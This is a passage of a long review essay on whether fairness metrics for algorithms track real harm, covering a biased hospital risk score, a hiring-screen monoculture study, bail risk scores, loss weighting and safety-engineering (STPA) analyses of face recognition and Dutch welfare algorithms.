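American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. By industry estimates, this software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used tool. Unlike most outside investigators, the team had the tool's inputs and scores, the outcome its developers chose to predict, and the patients' medical records.

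The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all with health insurance. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The software scored each patient by using the previous year's insurance claims, without using race, to predict how much their care would cost in the coming year. The hospital wanted to find the people with the greatest medical need. Spending was a convenient proxy for that need because insurers already record it and sicker people's care generally costs more.

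Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score, first by their later healthcare costs and then by how ill they were.

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average spending in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Average number of active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

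Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score from the software. Blood-pressure readings and lab tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern. An auditor who looked only at spending would have missed this and passed the software.

The scores differed in this way because the health system spends an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of medicine. Because the bias was in the spending itself, software that predicted spending perfectly would still have underrated the needs of Black patients.

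### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the software put forward automatically. To estimate this share without the bias, the team simulated swapping white patients above the cut-off for Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions. The swaps stopped when the patients at the margin were equally ill, and by then the selected group was 46.5% Black.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, present 46.5% as the share of Black patients that results from replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates what a new model could do, because the swaps used each patient's actual number of conditions, which isn't known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when a model predicted total spending and 26.7% Black when it predicted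 chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. Changing the target nearly doubled the share but left it well short of 46.5%.

The second model was less useful for controlling costs. Patients in its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the first model.

Doctors at this hospital did little to correct the scores, perhaps because they had no reason to suspect them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the team's test. If it had instead chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

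### Which metric would have caught it

Comparing selection rates would have been misleading here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those the software selected, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to be selected. An auditor who wanted equal selection rates might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. Checking calibration against spending would have made the software look even-handed, and only checking it against illness revealed the problem.

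Both sides of the argument can therefore cite this study. Defenders of metrics can point out that a simple comparison between groups, using the model's own scores, exposed a harm in software that affected millions of people, and that this led to a repair. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. That version reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure.

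Critics can answer that the comparison worked only because the researchers doubted the official target and had medical records to test it against. Few auditors have both the doubts and the records. An auditor given only the vendor's claims data, the scores and the costs might have published a favourable report without getting any figure wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues established who was ill and whom the software recommended for the programme, but even their study did not measure what happened to the patients who missed out. They ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on patients' test results in the same year, because such an effect would have distorted their comparison. The conclusion that patients suffered is reasonable, but it depends on the widely held belief that these programmes work. Nobody knows how many hospital stays or deaths the biased scores caused.

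### A search through 791 measures

If measurements of a model track harm, researchers should be able to show this for at least some measurements. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers, mainly from computing venues. For each measure, they recorded which component it assessed and what kind of harm it might indicate. Davis and colleagues cited this count to show how rarely researchers evaluate a full system.

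Of the 367 fairness measures, 87.5% examined the model or its output, and only 26.9% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Few papers discussed what threshold to use. With most of these measures, an auditor can calculate a number without knowing what value should cause concern.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users later experienced. A typical measurement, the HONEST score, is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It doesn't measure who read the completions or how they affected those readers.

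The measures also cluster around certain harms. The team linked 205 of them to social-system harms, all of which concerned either the environment or people's access to information and explanations. None dealt with political and civic harm, which includes wrongful arrest in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. A police force using face recognition software would therefore not find a ready-made measure of wrongful arrest in this collection.

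The review by Rismani and colleagues shows that computing researchers have proposed hundreds of measures and seldom checked them against what happened to people. The measures may still track harm, because the review looked for papers that proposed a measure, and researchers who follow people for years usually publish that work separately, often in medicine or economics. The database search also ended in August 2023, and one researcher made most of the judgements about which harm a measure signalled.

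Rismani and colleagues want to keep the measures. Most of the measures detect what system safety calls hazards, which are worth detecting even if they do not always lead to a loss. Rismani and colleagues object to reporting the level of a hazard as if it were the amount of harm.

### How often and how sure

An employer deciding whether to use a hiring tool needs to know how often it will treat a group unfairly as well as how large the average gap is. Risk scientists, who study dangers such as nuclear accidents and unsafe food, describe a risk by the severity of its consequences and the uncertainty about them. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, applied this standard to research on hiring tools. Of the 21 fairness metrics they examined, 20 expressed how severe the unfairness was and only one was a probability. Of 28 sets of published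 results, 21 gave single figures with no estimate of how much they might vary.

The count of metrics depends partly on how they are expressed. For example, anyone can turn an impact ratio into a probability by calculating it for many vacancies and counting how often it falls below 0.8. The missing estimates of variation are a more serious fault, because readers cannot recover them.

Wilson and colleagues showed the problem with data from an earlier experiment, in which language models ranked equally qualified résumés for real job descriptions. The résumés had names that signalled Black or white men and women. When the model GritLM chose between white and Black men, the impact ratio averaged 0.763, but it ranged from 0.042 to 1 across individual cases and fell below 0.8 in 55% of them.

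Wilson and colleagues then lowered the threshold to two-thirds, which they derived from a test of statistical significance. The share of harmful cases fell to 21%, although the rankings had not changed. Officials have used the four-fifths rule for decades, but there is no evidence that people start to suffer at 0.8. Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a range, in this case a chance of harm between about 20% and 57%. A range that wide may frustrate an employer, but it is less misleading than a single figure. Even so, "harm" here means an unequal ranking of invented candidates, not an effect on real applicants.

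Tools that pass on average can also fail for many individual vacancies if their impact ratios vary enough. Suppose a tool's impact ratio averages 0.85 across an employer's vacancies and the individual ratios follow a normal curve. About 16% of the vacancies fall below 0.8 if the standard deviation is 0.05, and about 31% do if it is 0.10.

### A hiring tool that passes on average

In June 2026 the trade press reported that hiring software could pass a bias audit and still discriminate (for example, Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The reports drew on *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and two other universities. The researchers obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications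 from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

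Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and the company's earlier research had also found no cause for concern. But these figures combine 1,746 positions, while people apply to particular jobs and US guidelines assess discrimination separately for each job.

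Dunham quotes Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, who imagines a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. The invented figures below show how these two effects can cancel out.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 (highest rate) |
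| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues calculated the impact ratio for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested.

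| Finding | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most favoured one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The problem positions made up about a tenth of all positions but affected a quarter of Black applicants' applications, because they attracted more than their share of applications. The ordinary impact ratio revealed the disparity once the researchers stopped pooling the positions, which is a reason not to see the study as a failure of auditing.

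It is harder to establish how much harm the disparity did. Positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, so a person without a recommendation probably had little chance of reaching a recruiter. But the researchers did not know whom the employers hired, how suitable the applicants were, or whether the games predicted good work. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the study probably missed some positions with adverse impact.

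### Turned down everywhere

Metrics for a single employer cannot show what happens to a person who applies to several employers that use the same vendor's software. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. If four employers had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, only about 3% of people would have been rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rates of the actual positions, and still found more people with no recommendations than it predicted, regardless of how many applications people had made.

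Part of the explanation is that the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, and some employers shared a model. In a simulation with 939 real applicants, every applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of the 495 available models. But those who applied only for the kinds of jobs that similar people sought would have needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of a recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

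To show that the pattern was unusual, the researchers compared it with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large firms. Rejections in that experiment matched the independent baseline almost exactly. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ, so employers would tend to reject some of the same people even if they shared no software. Without data on applicants' abilities, nobody can tell how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

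*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether passing the screen should matter so much. It discusses an argument by Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, that people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. The critics prefer to ask who ultimately gets the jobs. This seems right as a test of economic harm, since a recommendation that leads to no offer brings no income. But a person who can never get a human to read their application may still have a grievance.

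### What people do with a score

People who use a model can create a disparity that does not exist in the model. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites Megan Stevenson's research on Kentucky, where courts introduced a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants overall, but within each county, releases increased by similar amounts for both groups. The difference arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

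An auditor who compared the score's error rates would not have found this. The developers could not have fixed it either, because equalising every error rate would not have changed how an urban judge responded to a low score. Kentucky is one state and one kind of decision, but it shows that how people act on a model's output can matter as much as the output. In the hospital study, by contrast, doctors enrolled nearly the same mix of patients as the scores implied. How well a metric tracks harm therefore depends on the workplace, and an auditor has to find out how staff behave before relying on it.

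### When the goal itself is the problem

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit. One can object that this fails to treat defendants as responsible for their own choices, that they cannot easily challenge a score, or that their families and neighbourhoods suffer too. None of these objections depends on a comparison between groups, so they would all still apply to a score with equal error rates.

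A hiring tool that recommended people at random would pass any comparison of selection rates or error rates, given enough applicants. Vendors advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists tested a tool that scores video interviews, they got a much higher score for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

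In Narayanan's view, such tools demean applicants even when they treat all groups alike, because people have to guess what a machine will score highly. Employers also use them mostly to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in retail and call centres. An auditor who examines one tool at a time cannot detect that the burden falls mostly on applicants for low-paid work, because this depends on which jobs employers use the tools for.

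Ragnedda and Ruiu warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice into a technical target and an audit then makes that choice look authoritative. They propose that every audit of a consequential system also answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it and who suffers from its errors, and who can contest its decisions. The first question might have exposed the problem with the hospital software, since someone would have had to explain in writing why cost was a fair measure of need. Impact assessments such as Canada's already partly cover these questions, but a department can answer them badly and still proceed.

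### What defenders can reply

One can defend fairness metrics without claiming that they can justify a system. In their textbook, Narayanan, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt treat metrics as diagnostics that may reveal discrimination in a whole decision process, and reject using them as targets for developers to satisfy. Ragnedda and Ruiu also keep group error rates in their own test. On this view, a large gap in error rates between groups is a good reason to investigate, but equal rates do not show that a system is harmless.

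Some cases support the modest view. Narayanan lists several in which evidence of a disparity led to action. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, Facebook changed how it delivered advertisements, and British police revised a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. Narayanan credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes and considers such cases rare. Still, most arguments about a system's purpose have achieved less, and people whom a court will score anyway have an interest in how often their scores are wrong.

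Measuring the harm to people, instead of the model, can also inform the argument about purpose. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. This finding counts against detention by risk score, whatever the score's error rates.

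Critics also worry that bias audits take attention away from the purpose of a system. Vendors have gained good publicity from these audits. But Narayanan accepts that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reforms, so the critics' suspicion is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

### A study that could settle it

Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow the patients who missed out, and Bommasani and colleagues did not know who got the jobs. A decisive study would need to calculate the usual metrics before anyone used the system, then record what happened to people.

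Hospitals would be a good place to start. Researchers could run two models on the same patients, one that predicts spending and one that predicts illness. The models would give the same result for most patients, so the researchers would learn only from those whom one model selected and the other did not. Because the programme has too few places for everyone, a lottery would be a defensible way to allocate places among these patients. For a year or two, the researchers would record emergency admissions and deaths, and ask patients about pain, lost work and other problems that do not appear in medical records.

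The lottery would show how much exclusion harms patients in each group. Researchers could then estimate the total harm from each model's mistakes and check whether the model with the smaller gap in errors also produced the smaller gap in harm. If 30% of patients without help had an emergency admission, and help reduced this to 27%, a study would need about 3,500 people with a place and 3,500 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect it among Black patients alone, the study would need about 7,000 Black patients whom the two models disagreed about. One hospital with 6,079 Black patients would have too few, but a large insurer might have enough.

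A single pair of models would not show whether metrics track harm in general. Researchers would have to repeat the exercise at many sites with different models and record how staff used the scores. If sites with more unequal error rates consistently had more unequal harm, auditors could use error rates as a reasonable substitute for harm. If staff behaviour explained most of the differences between sites, as it did in Kentucky, auditors would have to measure harm directly and use error rates mainly to look for its causes.

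Lotteries are unsuitable for some systems. A court, for example, could hardly detain defendants at random. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends causal models for tracing long-term effects, such as how a scholarship lets a single parent work fewer hours, get better grades and enter law school. But many causal models can fit the same data, so researchers would need experiments or expert knowledge to choose between them.

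In hiring, researchers could link a vendor's recommendations to employment records and see how long rejected applicants stayed out of work. Bommasani and colleagues, whose access to the pymetrics records ended in December 2025, fear that findings like theirs will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that government agencies explore using investigative powers to obtain such data.

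## Can social harms be modelled as system losses?

The list of losses for the opioid risk score included both a patient's death and damage to a patient's reputation. Sceptics doubt that a method for preventing crashes can handle both. They disagree with its supporters partly because safety engineers and statisticians use the word "loss" differently.

In STPA, a loss is a category of outcome to prevent. Rismani and colleagues count any violation or disregard of something a stakeholder values as a loss. An analyst can therefore list "a claimant loses their home" without deciding how it compares with the other losses.

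In statistics, a loss is a number. The analyst gives each kind of harm a weight, multiplies it by how often the harm occurs, and adds up the results. The best policy is the one with the lowest total. The objection that nobody can put a price on dignity applies to this calculation, but it is no reason to leave dignity off an STPA list of losses, which doesn't require numerical weights.

### What the total depends on

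Suppose that the benefits department could use its model under either of two policies, with these invented results.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims flagged (false positives) | 40 | 10 |
| Overpayments missed (false negatives) | 10 | 25 |
| Total if a missed overpayment counts the same as a wrongful flag | 50 | 35 |
| Total if it counts twice as much | 60 | 60 |
| Total if it counts three times as much | 70 | 85 |

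If a wrongful flag counts as a loss of 1 and a missed overpayment as a loss of β, the total loss is 40 + 10β under policy A and 10 + 25β under policy B. Policy A has the lower loss only if β is greater than 2.

The same weight, β, determines when the model should flag a claim. If a claim has probability p of being an overpayment, the expected loss is 1 − p from flagging it and βp from ignoring it. Flagging has an equal or lower expected loss when p is at least 1/(1+β). The department should therefore flag any claim with at least a one-in-three chance of being an overpayment if β is 2, or at least a two-in-three chance if β is 0.5.

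*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses this formula to decide whether to offer a deceased donor's kidney to patients in the usual sequence or outside it. The paper tests seven values of β, chosen in advance and ranging from 0.1 to 9, and gives its main results for 0.5. A kidney with an estimated 50% chance of belonging in the usual sequence would be offered outside it at a β of 0.5, but within it at a β of 2. Testing several values shows how much the results depend on this weight, but the formula gives no reason to prefer one value.

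An auditor who reports only overall accuracy has still chosen a weight, perhaps without noticing. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it favours policy B. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that accuracy and AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, both amount to average losses under particular assumptions about the weights, so an auditor who reports only AUC also accepts its assumptions.

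### Who sets the weight

Medical researchers have asked people how they would trade one error against another. In a 2013 experiment, *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 75 patients and 50 professionals chose between two kinds of scan for bowel cancer. One detected 10 percentage points more of the cancers but gave more healthy people false alarms. The typical patient preferred it until it gave false alarms to an extra 85% of healthy people, whereas the typical professional stopped preferring it at an extra 25%. With cancer in 0.2% of the people scanned, the patient's limit is about 4,250 false alarms for each additional cancer found, and the professional's is about 1,250. A quarter of the participants would not trade one error against the other at all.

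Other surveys found very different trade-offs. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, participants accepted 205 extra false positives for each life saved. The same paper cites an estimate of about 48 for breast cancer, and another survey in which 37% of women were willing to accept 10,000. The questions and the diseases differed, which probably explains some of the spread. Still, a benefits department that wanted to treat its own errors like medical ones would have no standard weight to use.

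An average weight can also hide disagreement. If half the public set β at 1 and the other half at 5, the average of 3 would favour policy A, which half the public opposes. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a statistical method to look for groups with different preferences.

Cancer screening is a relatively easy case, because the person who risks a false alarm may also benefit from having a cancer found. With the benefits model, claimants suffer from the wrongful flags while the department recovers the money, so a department that sets β by itself has an obvious reason to set it high.

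STPA lets analysts start without weighting one loss against another. They can list both wrongful suspensions and undetected overpayments, then look for a design that prevents both. For example, if payments continue until an officer has spoken to the claimant, a wrongful flag does much less damage. This is an advantage over a calculation that compares only policies A and B. But Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank the losses, and sooner or later a design will require a ranking.

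### Nine losses from a face match

Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to police face recognition as well as the drug score. The FBI's main photo database alone received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, almost 9,000 a month. The team had no access to a police version of the software, so it worked from patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and testimony to Congress.

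The team found it easier to list losses to society separately from losses to individuals.

| Losses to society | Losses to individuals |
|---|---|
| Justice: wrongful convictions, missing convictions, less confidence in the system | Death, physical harm or harassment |
| Police time, staff, money and equipment | Opportunities, such as a job missed because of a wrongful arrest |
| Opportunity for a population or demographic group | Time, money and effort |
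| Privacy: a surveillance state, or the perception of one | Confidence in the justice system |
| | Privacy and autonomy |

A man may lose his job because of a wrongful arrest. Residents of a neighbourhood may stop reporting crimes because they no longer trust the police, even if most of them have never been arrested. A list of only individual losses could miss this loss of trust, while a list of only social losses could make the man's lost job look negligible.

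The team worked back from these nine losses to 21 hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten, and they would class some of the 21, such as operator error and mislabelled photographs, as causes of hazards. The longer list does allow some comparisons between hazards. The team linked investigators' cognitive bias to all nine losses, false matches to seven and missed matches to four.

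The analysis also produced 32 unsafe control actions, all in the developers' part of the system. One is failing to define measures of success that account for social effects. An investigator might then see a high accuracy figure with no warning about its limits and trust a match too much. In the team's example, a witness mistakenly confirms the match and police obtain a warrant for someone who merely looks like the culprit. Jatho and colleagues write that their method yields such scenarios mechanically. But journalists had already reported such arrests, so the example does not show that STPA would have predicted them.

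The team's tables also show that developers still need to choose numerical weights. Developers must set a threshold for reporting a match, and the team lists both too high and too low a setting as unsafe, because one produces more false matches and the other misses more culprits. They must also set a tolerance for social and ethical risk, which the team warns can be too high or too low. STPA identifies these decisions and who makes them, but it provides no way to choose the numbers.

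Even when software is highly accurate, somebody still has to decide whether its benefits justify its errors. Jatho and colleagues calculate that software with 99.9% accuracy would misidentify about 5,400 people if police used it on each of New York City's 5.4 million adults.

### Is a disparity a loss or a hazard?

Unequal benefits and harms were one of the five categories of loss in the drug-score analysis, but the face-recognition analysis classified unequal performance between demographic groups as a hazard. Four people worked on both analyses, so a difference in teams does not explain the change.

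The drug-score entry describes a disparity in what happens to patients, such as whether a pharmacy turns them away, while the face-recognition entry describes a disparity in how often the software makes mistakes, which may or may not lead to an arrest. The drug-score list also describes a disparity in scores as a possible cause of unequal treatment. On this view, a fairness metric that compares a model's errors measures a hazard, while unequal treatment is a loss.

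Whether unequal performance counts as a hazard or a loss affects what designers have to do. If it is only a hazard, a police force could reduce the danger by forbidding arrests based on a match alone. If it is a loss, that rule is not enough, because the software would still propose innocent people from one group as suspects more often. Someone who finds this demeaning even when no arrest follows has a good reason to count unequal performance as a loss.

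*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) gives "loss of fairness" as an example of a loss, while *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) treats unfairness as a hazard-like condition. "Loss of fairness" is too vague to guide a designer. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because the description is supposed to explain what "unsafe" means, and "unfair" has the same problem. "Qualified applicants from one group are rejected more often than those from another" would be more useful.

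### When people disagree about what counts as harm

Everyone agrees that a crashing aeroplane is unsafe. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no similar consensus about what counts as unsafe in AI, so they treat every potential harm as valid.

This makes the list of losses easy to start, but a company could fill it with its own interests and still satisfy the definition. Of the 14 losses in the three case studies, seven concern performance, such as efficiency, money or reputation. Five are social harms, such as lost privacy or diversity, and only two are threats to life or health.

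Defenders of STPA can reply that analysts have to write down the list of losses, and that Leveson and Thomas ask them to document any they deliberately exclude. In the sepsis study, for example, a reader can see that the list includes the doctor's reputation but not the distress that a false alarm causes parents. Parents could then ask for that distress to be added. This works only if the developers publish the list and respond to requests, and STPA cannot force them to do either.

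The disagreement is not peculiar to STPA, since people also argue about which fairness metric to use and which impacts to rate.

### A disparity is not an event

One could argue that safety methods are unsuited to analysing disparities because a disparity, unlike a crash, doesn't happen at a particular time and place. A difference between two groups' rejection rates exists only when someone compares many decisions, so no single applicant can experience it.

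Hazards in STPA are states, and some of them already involve comparisons. Leveson and Thomas often use the example of two aircraft that are closer together than the minimum separation, which describes the pair rather than either aircraft alone. An analyst could similarly define a hazard as one group's selection rate falling below 80% of another's over the last 1,000 decisions.

The analogy is weaker for feedback. Controllers can see the distance between two aircraft at any moment, but an employer may need months of decisions to distinguish a disparity from chance. By then, it will have rejected many applicants. The 80% threshold is also a convention, whereas a safe distance between aircraft depends on how quickly they can change course.

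A requirement that only limits the gap can also be met by doing more harm. If police wrongly arrest 10 people per 100,000 in one group and four in another, they could close the gap by wrongly arresting six more per 100,000 in the second group. To rule this out, analysts should list wrongful arrest as a loss whoever suffers it, and list the disparity separately. They also need to allow for justified differences, which Broccia and colleagues give an impact rating of "none".

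### Harms that build up slowly

STPA's definition of a loss does not require a sudden event, so it can cover a years-long decline in public confidence in the courts, even if no one can say when the loss occurred. Leveson and Thomas include environmental pollution among their examples, and Broccia and colleagues use "fairness debt" to describe problems that become harder and more expensive to fix the longer an organisation ignores them.

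Slow harms are harder to trace than to list. Jatho and colleagues linked self-reinforcing errors in face recognition to only one of their nine losses. Such errors may do little damage, or analysts may find it difficult to imagine consequences that take years to develop.

The larger problem is that many organisations may cause the harm together. More than 3,200 state and local police agencies in the US reported using face recognition by 2016. If each slightly reduced public trust, any one agency could correctly find that its own contribution was negligible, even though the combined effect was serious. To detect that effect, analysts would have to study the agencies together, which would make the analysis much larger.

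### Conflicting losses in Dutch social security

Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025) tried an analysis that crossed organisational boundaries. In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, they studied the two national agencies that run much of Dutch social security. After a scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, the Dutch government had asked the data protection authority to watch for systemic risks from algorithms. Segeren was an intern there at the time of the study.

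They began with actor analysis, a policy research method that maps who is involved in a problem, what each party wants and what power it has. They based the analysis on documents and expert interviews, and used the results to help choose six losses and three hazards for an STPA.

| Hazard | Losses that may follow |
|---|---|
| An algorithm uses flawed logic | Wrong benefit amounts, unjust or disproportionate investigations, inefficient help |
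| An algorithm uses flawed information | Benefits for people who are not entitled to them, wrong amounts, unjust or disproportionate investigations |
| Citizens misunderstand the role of algorithms | Benefits for people who are not entitled to them, unclaimed benefits, people unable to exercise their rights |

Reducing some of these losses can increase others. An agency that tries harder to stop people from receiving money they are not entitled to will probably also investigate more people who have done nothing wrong. This is the same trade-off as the choice between policies A and B, and listing both losses does not resolve it.

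The actor analysis helps explain why the agencies find the choice difficult. Segeren and colleagues describe them as caught in "double binds". They must serve citizens but also enforce the rules against them. They are supposed to consider each person's circumstances while treating everyone equally, and to be careful while automating more of their work.

Politicians have also shifted their emphasis, from efficiency and fighting fraud in the early 2010s to care and service after the scandal, and recently back to efficiency. In the numerical version, β has changed with these priorities. Ranking the losses for these agencies is therefore a political decision, even in a safety document.

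The wider view revealed dangers that an audit of one agency could miss. The agencies exchange data through a shared network, so an error or an incompatible definition in one database can affect a decision elsewhere, sometimes automatically. Segeren and colleagues also found that the new watchdog had no formal powers at the time and that interest groups had little power, so a safety requirement addressed to either would have achieved little.

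But the analysis became less specific as it grew. "Flawed logic" could describe a fault in almost any benefits system. The study also did not turn its hazards into specific constraints, a step that Segeren and colleagues left out of scope and say proved difficult. The third hazard is worded as if citizens were at fault, although the researchers attribute the misunderstanding to complicated policies and a lack of transparency.

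They concluded that actor analysis accommodated people's values more easily than STPA did. Dobbe also helped write the guideline for using STPA on AI, so the conclusion doesn't come from hostility to the method.

### Who draws the map

An STPA depends so heavily on what its team knows that the choice of members matters. Jatho and colleagues' face-recognition team consisted of four machine-learning researchers and an STPA expert, with no police officer, defence lawyer or victim of a wrongful arrest. Rismani and colleagues, whose expertise is mainly technical, acknowledge that analysts' values affect the result too.

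An obvious remedy is to involve other people. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* does this in its study of Avola, software that applies welfare law to individual cases and advises a Dutch city's caseworkers on who is eligible for benefits. The city describes Avola in its public register of algorithms.

Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them attended the mapping workshops. Each received a large printed diagram, based mainly on the register, and a worksheet with 11 questions. They marked up their diagrams individually for 40 minutes, then discussed their changes and continued to add to the diagrams. The researchers combined the six diagrams.

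Participants' additions depended on their work. The civil society participants added ways to complain, including the courts and the data protection authority, and asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments. Municipal employees added the political chain of command above the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least, mainly counsellors and youth organisations that could help citizens.

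The researchers used the combined map to write four loss scenarios, each of which involves a different safeguard.

| Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| A caseworker makes the final decision | Avola uses outdated personal data, and the caseworker trusts its advice because the software supposedly just applies the law |
| Citizens can complain | Staff handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices a pattern or asks the developer for a correction |
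| The ombudsman can investigate | The city's assessment mentions legal tests but does not describe them |
| Outsiders can go to court | They cannot show how often Avola is wrong, because the city has not recorded an error rate |

In the case behind the last scenario, the city was asked about error metrics on the assessment form. It answered that errors were so marginal that "no number can be attached", which would be of little use to an ombudsman or a court.

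The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers found no evidence in the city's assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. But the scenarios show how several safeguards could fail one after another for the same claimant. The researchers report that they could not have identified these dangers from the register alone. They also had interviews and internal documents, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the workshops.

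Neither welfare claimants nor the caseworkers who use Avola took part in the workshops. The participants worked mostly on the map, so the researchers apparently still decided what counted as a loss. A claimant might have added the humiliation of repeatedly having to prove the same facts. The workshops therefore address only part of the objection about who does the analysis.

The ombudsman's staff had a more basic complaint. One called the systems view "a completely different way of thinking" from their own work, which starts with the person affected. Another pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. The researchers accept that such maps cannot convey the human story. A list of losses can include "denial of benefits", but someone still has to find out how the denial affected a particular family.

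### When the system itself is the harm

STPA usually begins with a system that somebody wants. Leveson and Thomas explain that "aircraft in flight" cannot be a hazard, even though flying can lead to a crash, because otherwise nobody would build aircraft. They also count failure to complete a mission, such as a surveillance mission, as a loss. An analyst who followed these examples for a police camera network could list too little surveillance as a loss, even though a resident might object to any surveillance.

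The face-recognition study partly answers this worry, because it counts a surveillance state and harm to individual privacy as losses. But its hazards mostly concern software mistakes or human misuse. One hazard is that the real culprit is missing from the database, and the team warns developers that failing to add new adults is unsafe. The dangers it links to updating the database include errors, tampering and attempts to evade recognition. The study does not list adding people whom nobody suspects of a crime as a separate hazard, although by one estimate half of American adults were in police face-recognition systems by 2016.

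Under STPA, the team could instead have defined the hazard as "police can search the faces of people they do not suspect". The only effective requirement might then have been a much smaller database or no face recognition. Jatho and colleagues accept that the best response to a risk may be to redesign the system to remove it, and their drug-score analysis found that merely giving a doctor a score could be dangerous.

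A police force that has already bought the software is unlikely to commission an analysis with that result. Before listing hazards, analysts could ask the people affected whether they would accept the system if it made no mistakes. If many would refuse, better safeguards would not meet their objection, and a city council or legislature should decide whether to have the system.

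## Which approach tells engineers what to change?

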